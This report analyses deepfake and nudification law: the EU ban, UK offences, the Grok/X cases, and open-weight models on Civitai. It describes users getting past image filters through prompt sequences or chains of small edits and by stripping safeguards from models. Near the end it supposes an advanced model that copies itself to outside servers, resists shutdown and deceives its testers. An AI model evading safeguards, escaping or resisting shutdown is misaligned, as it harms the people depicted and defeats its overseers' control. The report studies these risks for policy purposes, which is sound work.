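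The ban covers only images, video, audio and "similar material", so a text-only model on its own is outside it, however capable the model is. Such a model can write a sexual story about a real woman, who may find it as humiliating as a picture. The directive's definition of child abuse material also concerns visual depictions and live performances. A small image generator that runs on a laptop can fall within the ban. A text model can write prompts for an image generator or operate one as an agent, and if a company sold the two together, the test would apply to the combined product.

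### Whether a published model is a system

The ban refers throughout to AI systems. According to a recital of the original 2024 AI Act, a model is only a component, and it becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot or an undressing website is clearly a system, but a file of model weights on a hosting site may not be.

The wording of the new regulation gives some support to the view that the ban does not cover weights alone. In a provision on correcting bias, the European Parliament and Council wrote "AI systems and models", so they presumably knew how to include models. If they left models out of Article 5 deliberately, a developer could publish the weights of an unfiltered image generator without breaking the ban, and responsibility would fall on whoever built a product around the generator.

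However, Article 5(1a) mentions a system's training and architecture, and Recital 12 lists data cleaning and refusal training among the safeguards and refers to open-source releases. These references suggest that the ban reaches beyond the interface. They don't settle the question, because a company can train its own model for a hosted product, and a developer can release a complete system, including its interface, under an open-source licence. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source software does not cover systems that fall under Article 5.

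The doubt matters most when separate groups publish the parts. One developer releases weights, another releases a free program that can run any weights, and a user combines the two at home. All three might fall outside the ban, because neither developer supplied the finished system and the user is a private individual. Yet the combination works as well as an undressing app. An adapter that lets a model generate nude images of one actress is an even smaller part, so its maker could argue that it is neither a system nor a model. A hosting site that lets visitors try the model or adapter in a browser is probably offering a system and so can't make this argument.

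The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Even the final version will not be conclusive. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's earlier guidelines on Article 5 are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. There are also few precedents, because the Commission's review had found no reported breaches of the older prohibitions in Article 5, according to digitalGOV's June 2026 summary.

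### What open-source developers wanted

While Parliament and the member states were negotiating, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but worried that it would endanger open-source AI. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued on its behalf in *Addition to the AI Act* that no provider can guarantee that users won't get around its safeguards. They wanted the law to punish only providers that had failed to adopt adequate safeguards.

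The final text largely grants this for systems with a lawful purpose. It also adopts a definition of consent close to the one they proposed, and it leaves out pictures of people who don't exist.

If someone strips the safeguards from a model and builds an undressing app on it, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted that person, not the original developer, to be liable. The regulation makes the app's provider liable because the app is a new system with a forbidden purpose. But no rule in it releases the original developer from liability, who could also be liable if the safeguards were removed without significant modification.

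AlgorithmWatch argued against banning systems whose safeguards people can bypass only "with considerable effort", whereas the test in the final regulation is technical modification. Suppose a user spends three weeks finding a sequence of prompts that makes a hosted generator produce nudes. The user has made a considerable effort without modifying anything, and once the sequence is public, anyone can repeat it in a minute. The regulation deals with this better than AlgorithmWatch's wording would have, because it requires the provider to correct reported misuse.

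The organisation's brief was stricter than the ban in two other ways. It called for image editors to obtain consent before producing any picture of a real person, sexual or not, with exceptions for art and satire, and for apps to disclose which model they run on. The disclosure rule would have helped regulators, who may need to find out whether a dozen undressing sites all run the same open model.

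Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, worried that the EU's ban on providers is too narrow. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated pictures of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. These sites don't supply an AI system or make pictures, so the ban doesn't obviously apply to them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models.

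The EU could reconcile these two positions by punishing people who adapt open models for abuse, and the sites that send customers to them, without making the original developer responsible for every adaptation. The present text does this only in part, because it has no clear rule for people who adapt models or for sites that link to them.

### Fines and enforcement

Breaking the ban carries the AI Act's highest penalty. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Stanciuc reports that the higher of the two sums applies to large companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €700 million.

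For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps the fine at the lower sum instead. An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million would owe at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. The penalties most threaten large companies with general-purpose generators, which have other reasons to avoid a scandal. An order to leave the market is a greater threat than the fine to a small service that exists to undress people.

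The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, shares enforcement with national authorities. It supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. For example, the AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot from a leading AI company, while a national regulator would supervise an undressing site that runs somebody else's open model.

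The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, demand access to its system and order it to keep documents. It can accept promises from the company and make them binding, or order it to correct or withdraw the system. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. But the ban gives the AI Office no role in approving a generator before release. The provider judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and a regulator may examine that judgement later.

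The European Commission says individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. It has opened an online complaint form for systems that the AI Office supervises.

### Britain's offences and its testing defence

The British government has relied on criminal law. Its measures are in the Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced in February 2025 and which appears to have become law in 2026. Shultz and colleagues describe Britain's 48-hour removal rule, which ministers had planned to add to the bill, as newly enacted. Governments often bring new offences into force some time after Parliament passes them, so prosecutors may not yet be able to use every part of the law.

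As introduced, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It defined a generator as anything, including a program or electronic information, that someone had made or adapted to create such images. An adapter trained on abuse images fits this definition as electronic information, whether or not it is a system, so the bill avoids the EU's difficulty with models and systems.

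The offence also applies earlier than the EU ban. Someone who trained such an adapter and kept it on their own computer without releasing it would be guilty even if they had never generated anything with it. But whether the offence applies depends on what the tool is for. It would not cover a general-purpose image generator with poor filters, while the EU's test could, because of the missing safeguards.

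In December 2025 British ministers promised a similar offence for creating or supplying undressing tools. It is close to the first branch of the EU test, which concerns a system's purpose. The main difference is that a British court could punish the developer personally, while the EU ban mostly leads to fines for companies.

Safety testing also poses a legal problem in both systems. To find out whether a generator can make child abuse images, a tester has to try to make some, which is normally a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. Authorised testers who kept to the conditions would know in advance that they were acting lawfully.

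The EU regulation leaves the legal protection of testers to its member states. Recital 13 accepts testing a system's compliance as a legitimate activity, but the exception in Article 5(1)(bb) applies only where national law has a "without right" defence, under which conduct is criminal only if the person had no legal authority for it. A tester could be safe in one member state and at risk of prosecution in another. The prohibition on fake nudes of adults has no such exception, but testers can work around this by using photographs of colleagues who have consented.

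The British proposal would permit these tests but not require them. The EU ban doesn't expressly require them either, but a provider would struggle to show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work if it had never tried to break them.

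## Enforcement against hosted services and downloadable models

The EU's ban on generators without adequate safeguards is only days old, so evidence of how regulators deal with an offending generator has to come from cases under other laws. The biggest case concerns Grok, which runs on servers controlled by its developer, xAI. xAI could change what Grok would draw within days, and eventually did. Nobody can make such a change to every copy of an image model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

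### Grok's pictures on X

Users of the social network X can call on Grok's account in public threads. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that all users got Grok's image generation and editing tools in December 2025. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a sexual fake used to involve finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else; on X, it took a single reply.

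Image requests to Grok surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

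Two groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexual. One of them, the Times, ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures of women and the other to find sexual content, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images made by Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result as 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, that is about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the CCDH scaled up to more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images,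 sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. The group also counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate edited photographs of real women from pictures of invented ones. The 3 million is not a count of victims or crimes. Many of the pictures would fall outside the EU's new ban, which doesn't cover images of women in ordinary bikinis.

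Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a much lower figure from the AI detection company Copyleaks, which found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The Times's estimate works out at almost 140 a minute. Copyleaks described its figure as conservative and based it on the images it could observe on the day the surge began.

### What xAI changed

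On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images dropped sharply. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later X said nobody could use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported a narrower promise, to stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal.

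Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

Fontana and colleagues measured how many sexualised fakes of real people remained among Grok's public replies on X. Between 19 February and 27 March, they used ten accounts to sample the replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made a picture in roughly 51,000 of them, and the pictures were still available in about 50,000. An AI model and human annotators found that around 3% of these, or 1,500 conversations, contained a sexualised fake of a real person. The true share could be slightly higher, because X may have deleted some of the missing pictures for breaking its rules.

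That 3% isn't directly comparable with the January figures, which include pictures of people who don't exist. But the fall from 41% or 65% is too large to explain easily by different definitions, so the restrictions probably worked for most requests. The abuse still continued throughout the five weeks. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women, and almost a quarter were private individuals.

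Many users got their pictures through a series of small edits to clothing, pose or background. A filter that checks each request separately can miss the cumulative effect, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that assess the whole conversation. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on Grok's platform.

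### The cases against X and xAI

| Authority | Law | Main issue | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Whether X assessed and limited illegal content | Opened 12 January 2026; narrowed in October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform | Opened 26 January 2026; undecided |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | How X and xAI used personal data, and whether they had safeguards | Opened 3 February 2026 |
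| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Whether the companies misled the public about safeguards | Sued on 23 November 2026 |

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make broadband providers block the site. By mid-October Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside children's access to harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. The fault had little to do with Grok, but the fix shows how quickly a company can change a service it hosts when it wants to.

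Ofcom has much less power over Grok outside X. The Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. If the man in the earlier example asked for a fake nude of his coworker in a public thread on X, the platform's duties on illegal content would apply. They wouldn't apply if he asked in Grok's app, although he would be committing the new offence of creating the image. The app's operator might only have to check that he was an adult.

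The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is looking at how xAI both developed and deployed Grok. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a review of how a company built a model, but it is limited to personal data.

The European Commission's case covers a duty that applied before release. Under the Digital Services Act, before adding Grok functions that would critically affect the platform's risks, X had to assess them and send the Commission a report. The Commission says it will examine whether X did so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026) found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

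Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new ban when it hadn't yet enforced its existing law. The criticism is fair in the Grok case, because enforcing that law would have made X assess the risk in advance. It is weaker for small undressing sites, because the duty to assess such risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines.

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act after a two-year investigation, fining X €120 million in late 2025 over the blue checkmarks on users' accounts. If the Grok case also takes two years, the Commission will decide it in early 2028. X is challenging the 2025 fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

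Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged conduct, and a court order barring further violations. It alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, instructed Grok to "assume good intent", and made misleading statements in January about their fixes. Oregon has filed a similar suit. Grok's developer, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly.

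xAI made a related argument in July, when it sued a user in South Carolina, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company was itself facing lawsuits that argued it was responsible. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a court could hold a user responsible for a picture and the company responsible for misleading people about its safeguards. But a claim about misleading statements depends on what the company promised, so a developer that openly advertised a generator with no safeguards would be harder to sue on that ground.

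xAI made its main changes before any of these authorities had decided anything. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans, several governments were investigating, and the publicity was terrible, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. Apple and Google could have put pressure on the company by removing Grok from their app stores, as they had done with similar apps from other developers. As of late January they had not, according to Engadget.

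Restricting the tool also did not remove the images it had already made. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts.

### Models that anyone can download

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found most of the deepfake model variants they counted on Civitai, where uploaders had tagged them "Celebrity". For closer examination, they took variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open-weight models, from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large repository. Nearly all of the deepfake variants in that group depicted women.

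Not all of the women were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" variants had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the first Flux models came out. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters in the study were made to depict identifiable people.

The study doesn't show how many sexual fakes people made with these files. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, so they had to rely on names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such words because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people. At the time it didn't ban the models themselves, so an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising a model with innocent examples.

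Some users also paid others to make such models. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 "bounties" (public requests with a reward attached) posted on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 were for deepfakes of real people, mostly famous women, and that some of these were explicit despite the site's rules. A small group of users posted most of the deepfake requests. Uploads were also concentrated, with one person responsible for 975 of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted. A site could therefore remove a lot of this material by banning relatively few accounts.

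Civitai has shown that it can keep models of a particular type off its site when it looks for them. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to produce photorealistic images of children. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and was removing another five to ten models a month.

### Attempts to withdraw data and models

Withdrawing a training set after developers have used it has little effect on their models. Developers trained the first Stable Diffusion models on LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to web images with captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,000 of its entries appeared to lead to child sexual abuse material, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took it offline and in August 2024 published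 a new version without 2,236 suspect links. The new version is safer for future developers, but releasing it did not change the models already trained on the old one.

In the same week, Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from Hugging Face and described this as the planned retirement of an old research model. Other people re-uploaded their copies. A few months later, version 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on the same site, according to Hawkins and colleagues' study.

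Payment companies have had more influence over the sites. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor over sexual content, and it then banned models that depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media reported that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made such models harder to find, though it couldn't remove the copies people already had.

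Some publishers now take more care before release. Black Forest Labs said it had filtered sexual images from the training data for a Flux image editor it published in 2025, and had worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images. The editor's licence also required anyone who ran the model to filter or review its output. The company can enforce the licence against a business it can locate, but it is unlikely to find out when someone breaks the terms at home.

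### What an order can achieve

| Order | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the filters | Applies to every later request | Reaches only new downloads, and users can remove the filters |
| Switch off image editing | Ends it everywhere, or in one country | Existing copies still work |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all use of it | Makes it harder to find; existing copies still work |
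| Hand over records | The operator may know who asked for what | Nobody has a central record |
| Pay a fine | Puts the operator's income at risk | May deter the publisher or site from future releases |

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. People can copy it as often as they like and run it without an internet connection, and the publisher cannot switch it off. To recall it, a government would have to find everyone with a copy, in every country, and make sure they deleted it.

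Orders against hosting sites are still worthwhile, because many people will use whatever is easiest to find. A teenager who can't find an undressing tool through a search engine or an app store may give up, though a committed user will ask for a copy in a forum. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* tracked three forums where people make sexual fakes. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, a new US regulation did not reduce this activity on the forums.

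### What carries over to advanced AI

The distinction between hosted services and downloaded files also applies to more powerful models. If a company keeps a model on servers it controls, a government can order the company to add safeguards, remove a feature or shut the model down. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have a manageable number of companies to supervise.

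However, regulators may act too late even against a hosted service. Grok had posted its 4.4 million images before Ofcom opened a case. A company can learn from the first million sexual fakes and prevent many of the rest. But if a future model could help someone start an epidemic, a single successful request might lead to most of the damage, and changing the model afterward would not undo it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer correct the model. It has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe to publish, and it would lose that chance if someone stole the weights. For a while, a very large model would be easier to contain than an image generator that runs on a home computer, because most people would need to rent hardware to run the large model, and a government could regulate the rental companies. That advantage would shrink as hardware improved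 and developers made smaller versions of the model.

Blocking a model's release can also hinder research on deepfakes. Ghosh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort requests on Civitai, but OpenAI's models would not process the most explicit pictures. Fontana and colleagues analysed Grok's pictures with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers.

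## The argument that deepfake laws are a first step towards governing advanced AI

Some of the people who campaigned for deepfake laws in early 2024 hoped that the laws would also prepare governments for much more powerful AI. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, made this case most openly. He believed that AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity within ten years. In January 2024 he went to Davos, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, to talk about deepfakes, and he explained why in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. His argument has four premises:

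1. Nearly everyone agrees that deepfakes are bad, so politicians can act against them now.
2. Punishing the people who misuse AI is not enough.
3. Liability has to cover the whole supply chain, including everyone who develops, distributes or hosts the technology.
4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, poses the same kind of problem. A society that learns to deal with deepfakes will be better prepared for it.

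The interviewer objected that people often can't tell from a picture which system made it. Leahy replied that the law wouldn't have to catch every offender, because the risk of punishment would change developers' decisions. For example, if a researcher who publishes a better face-swapping model has a 2% chance of having to pay $5 million, publishing it has an expected cost of $100,000 instead of nothing.

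Leahy proposed a separate measure for AGI itself, a compute cap. Countries would agree, at least for a time, not to build computers above a certain size or run AI experiments that use more than a set amount of computation. He described both measures as first steps, not long-term solutions. The deepfake law was supposed to give politicians practice at holding developers responsible. He did not claim that it would contain AGI, and countries could agree on a compute cap without passing a deepfake law first.

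### ControlAI's proposal

Leahy gave only an outline. A month later Miotti and Wasil published a detailed plan for ControlAI, which also drafted bills for Britain and the United States. They observe that a few companies build the generators and supply the computing power, while billions of people could use the generators to make a fake. Their plan would make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake and let victims sue. Companies would be liable for negligence, that is, only if they had failed to take reasonable precautions.

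| Company | Precautions | Precedent that Miotti and Wasil cite |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Limit the model's ability to make sexual or fraudulent fakes; train it to refuse; show that users can't easily get around these measures; keep illegal material out of the training data | GPS chips, which must stop working above a certain speed so that nobody can use them in weapons |
| Model provider, which gives users access to a model | Verify accounts, look for attempts to make deepfakes, cut off abusive users | Banks' identity checks against money laundering |
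| Computing provider | Monitor customers and cut off those who make deepfakes | The same checks by banks |

Miotti and Wasil apply the plan to the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden. They thought existing law might apply to the person who made the fake but would require nothing of the companies whose services that person used. Under their plan, a voice-cloning company that failed to monitor its customers would also face a lawsuit and penalties.

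The most far-reaching precaution is to offer models only through an interface that the company can switch off. Miotti and Wasil, who want providers to do this, expect that malicious users would then have no other way to get the technology. A court that took this literally would treat publishing the weights of a good image or voice generator as negligent in itself. The EU's new ban on generators without adequate safeguards doesn't go that far. For advanced AI, keeping the weights private could matter more than any filter, because nobody can recall them once they've been downloaded.

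Miotti and Wasil say little about advanced AI. They suggest in their conclusion that deepfake policy could put guardrails in place against later threats, and they cite two of their own papers, one on extinction risk and one on a global compute cap. Otherwise, they base their case for the plan on the harm deepfakes do.

### The open letter and the coalition

On 21 February 2024, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published an open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). It has the same title as a policy summary that ControlAI had issued three weeks earlier. The signatories asked governments to:

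1. make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even when the children are fictional;
2. set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps to spread them; and
3. require software developers and distributors to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if people can get around the preventive measures too easily.

More than 300 experts had signed the letter when it came out (PR Newswire, *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter*, 2024). Two days later it had more than 850 signatures (Bloomberg Government, *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes*, 2024), and the total eventually reached 1,655. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (Tong, *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter*, 2024).

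Many signatories had probably never considered Leahy's argument. The letter opens by mentioning experts who think AI could seriously harm humanity, but the reasons it lists are closer to daily life, such as pornography, fraud, elections and performers' livelihoods. It also says that signatories may have different reasons for supporting it. An actor could sign to protect her work and have no opinion about AGI, so the signatures can't be counted as support for the idea that deepfake laws are a first step.

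However, the organisers' interest in larger risks was easy to discover. The Center for AI Safety, best known for a 2023 statement on extinction risk, helped prepare or promote the letter. The website hosting the letter belongs to a company funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has paid for much work on catastrophic risks from AI.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, says on its project page *Combatting Deepfakes* that it launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in the same month. The campaign's coalition included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the student group Encode Justice. The institute also analysed bills in Congress and recommended changes that would make developers accountable. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* says that ControlAI led the coalition and that most of its members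 came from outside the field of AI risk. A campaign about extinction would have struggled to recruit some of them.

### Agreement about the harm and about the remedy

Polls and legislative votes are good evidence of broad opposition to deepfakes. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) cites a British poll in which 86% of respondents supported a ban and 5% opposed one. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew Research Center finding that 77% of Americans favour restrictions. The US Senate passed both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent.

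People who agree that a fake is harmful can still disagree about who should be held responsible. Agreement is strongest on sexual fakes and the individuals who share them, and weaker when a law affects political satire or the makers of general-purpose tools. Judges struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, and xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools in court. A poll about "a ban on deepfakes" doesn't measure support for suing the developer of an image model that has many other uses.

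This weakens Leahy's argument, because a government gets practice for advanced AI only from rules that bind developers, and the laws that passed most easily bind users and platforms. Leahy told TIME he was worried about laws that have symbolic value but do nothing. A law that only punishes someone for posting a deepfake of a coworker would do almost nothing to control AGI.

He was right that punishing users is not enough to stop deepfakes, since users make them far faster than prosecutors bring charges. Lawsuits by victims are no better, as *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) explains. The victim often can't find out who made the picture, and if she does, that person may be abroad or a teenager with no money.

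### Who in the supply chain should be liable

Leahy compared deepfakes with child sexual abuse material, for which the law punishes anyone who produces, distributes, hosts or views it. But those offences concern the images, so the producer is the abuser who takes the photograph, not the company that made the camera. The developer of a general-purpose image model resembles the camera maker in some ways, because most customers use the product lawfully. Britain does have an offence for tools that generate abuse images, but it applies only to those made or adapted for that purpose.

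A camera maker can't do much about what people photograph, though, while a developer can clean the training data, block requests and inspect the results. This makes the law on defective products a better model. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that American courts could apply it to AI companies without waiting for new legislation. To win, the woman whose coworker faked a nude picture of her would have to show that:

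1. the generator is a product;
2. its design was defective because it lacked safety measures that were worth their cost;
3. the company owed her a duty of care; and
4. the defect caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

American law is unsettled on whether software is a product. In 2025, a Florida judge hearing a case over a teenager's suicide decided that a chatbot app was a product for that claim, which helps someone suing the maker of a deepfake generator. The test for a defect compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If checking uploaded photographs would cost the company $3 million a year and prevent $30 million in harm, a generator without those checks is defective.

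The woman never used the generator, but courts increasingly recognise a duty to anyone a product could foreseeably injure, and AI companies would struggle to claim they didn't foresee sexual deepfakes. The company would argue that her coworker caused the harm, but Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare it to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is responsible even though a child pulls the trigger.

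Compensation is a harder problem. In product cases, courts usually award compensation for emotional harm only when it results from a physical injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues therefore suggest that victims could claim the company's profits. This might mean the $3 million it saved by leaving out the checks or, on a stricter view, everything it earned from the defective generator. They describe the remedy as extreme, and a court might well hesitate to give one victim a company's entire income from a product.

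A company could avoid liability by making sexual images traceable to the user, or by preventing such images from showing identifiable people. For example, it could let users make sexual images only from text, not from uploaded photographs. That would protect the woman in the earlier example, since the model has never learned her face, but it wouldn't protect a famous actress if the model could generate her likeness from her name.

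Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are much more lenient than ControlAI towards open models. They suggest that a developer could meet its duty with a licence that forbids users from removing the safeguards, even if some users break it. They accept that determined people will get around any safeguard, and rely on the extra effort to discourage casual users. Miotti and Wasil's requirement that companies keep the power to withdraw access would prevent far more abuse, but it would also take open image models away from the artists and researchers who use them lawfully.

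In *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2024) looked to criminal law instead. She pointed out that a new EU directive on violence against women would make it a crime to help someone publish a sexual deepfake. On the broadest reading, a developer commits this crime by supplying the generator. This argument is plausible for a website that advertises its ability to undress women, but much weaker for a general-purpose model, because helping with a crime normally requires some knowledge of it. Tsalidis also acknowledges that some EU countries don't accept that a company can commit a crime.

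### From many users to one developer

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite the law professor Catherine Sharkey, who argues that product liability suits AI in general because developers know the most about their models' defects and can fix them most cheaply. This reasoning applies to some dangers of advanced AI. A company selling a chatbot that helped people attack power grids would be in a similar position to one selling a poorly filtered image generator.

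Leahy's main fear, however, was that people might build AI that was better than they are at science, business and manipulation without knowing how to control it. For example, a developer might train such a model, use it only for internal research, and find that it has copied itself to outside servers and is resisting shutdown. A single company with one expensive model could then endanger everyone, whereas deepfakes do most of their damage because a huge number of people can use cheap models, and each fake usually hurts one person or a few.

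The table shows which of the proposed legal tools would still be useful in that situation.

| Tool | Would it apply to the unreleased model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for making or sharing fakes | No | There is no fake and no user |
| Product liability | Probably not | The company hasn't sold the model |
| Safeguards that users can't easily bypass | Only if the law required them before release | They block users' requests, not the model's own actions |
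| Access that the company can withdraw | Partly | It keeps the weights in the company's hands but doesn't stop the model from escaping |
| Negligence | Yes | Victims can sue only after the harm, and only for as much as the company can pay |
| Checks by computing providers | Yes, if the developer rents its computers | Some of the largest developers own theirs |

Negligence is the most flexible of these tools because it doesn't require a sale or a particular kind of content. But its effect on a developer's decisions shrinks as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. It therefore has about a twentieth of the incentive it should have to be careful. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be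 left to sue. Leahy's point that the law doesn't need to catch every offender works for deepfakes because there are many offenders and each does limited harm.

The argument is stronger for checks by computing providers, because these can work in advance. Miotti and Wasil note that other experts had already recommended such checks to help governments spot sudden threats from AI. A cloud company that knows its customers could report an unusually large training run as well as a deepfake website. But making a deepfake takes so little computation that a law written for deepfakes would probably require cloud companies to look for activity very different from a large training run.

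Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect safeguards against sexual fakes to reduce political fakes too, which is reasonable because the same generators make both. There is no similar reason to expect those safeguards to help with loss of control, because a developer can't use a nudity filter to find out whether a model is deceiving the people who test it.

Governments could apply experience from regulating deepfakes to advanced AI. Officials who inspect image generators would learn how developers test models and where they cut corners, and legislators might get used to the idea that a developer has duties to people who never used its product. These benefits are real, but governments also learn from deepfakes to wait for harm before tightening the rules, and that habit would be dangerous with an AI that could escape human control.

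### The dispute over deepfakes as an opening issue

ControlAI itself gave up this approach. Its deepfake campaign ended in June 2024, and that December it began briefing British legislators directly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the risk of extinction. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act at once instead of waiting for another warning.

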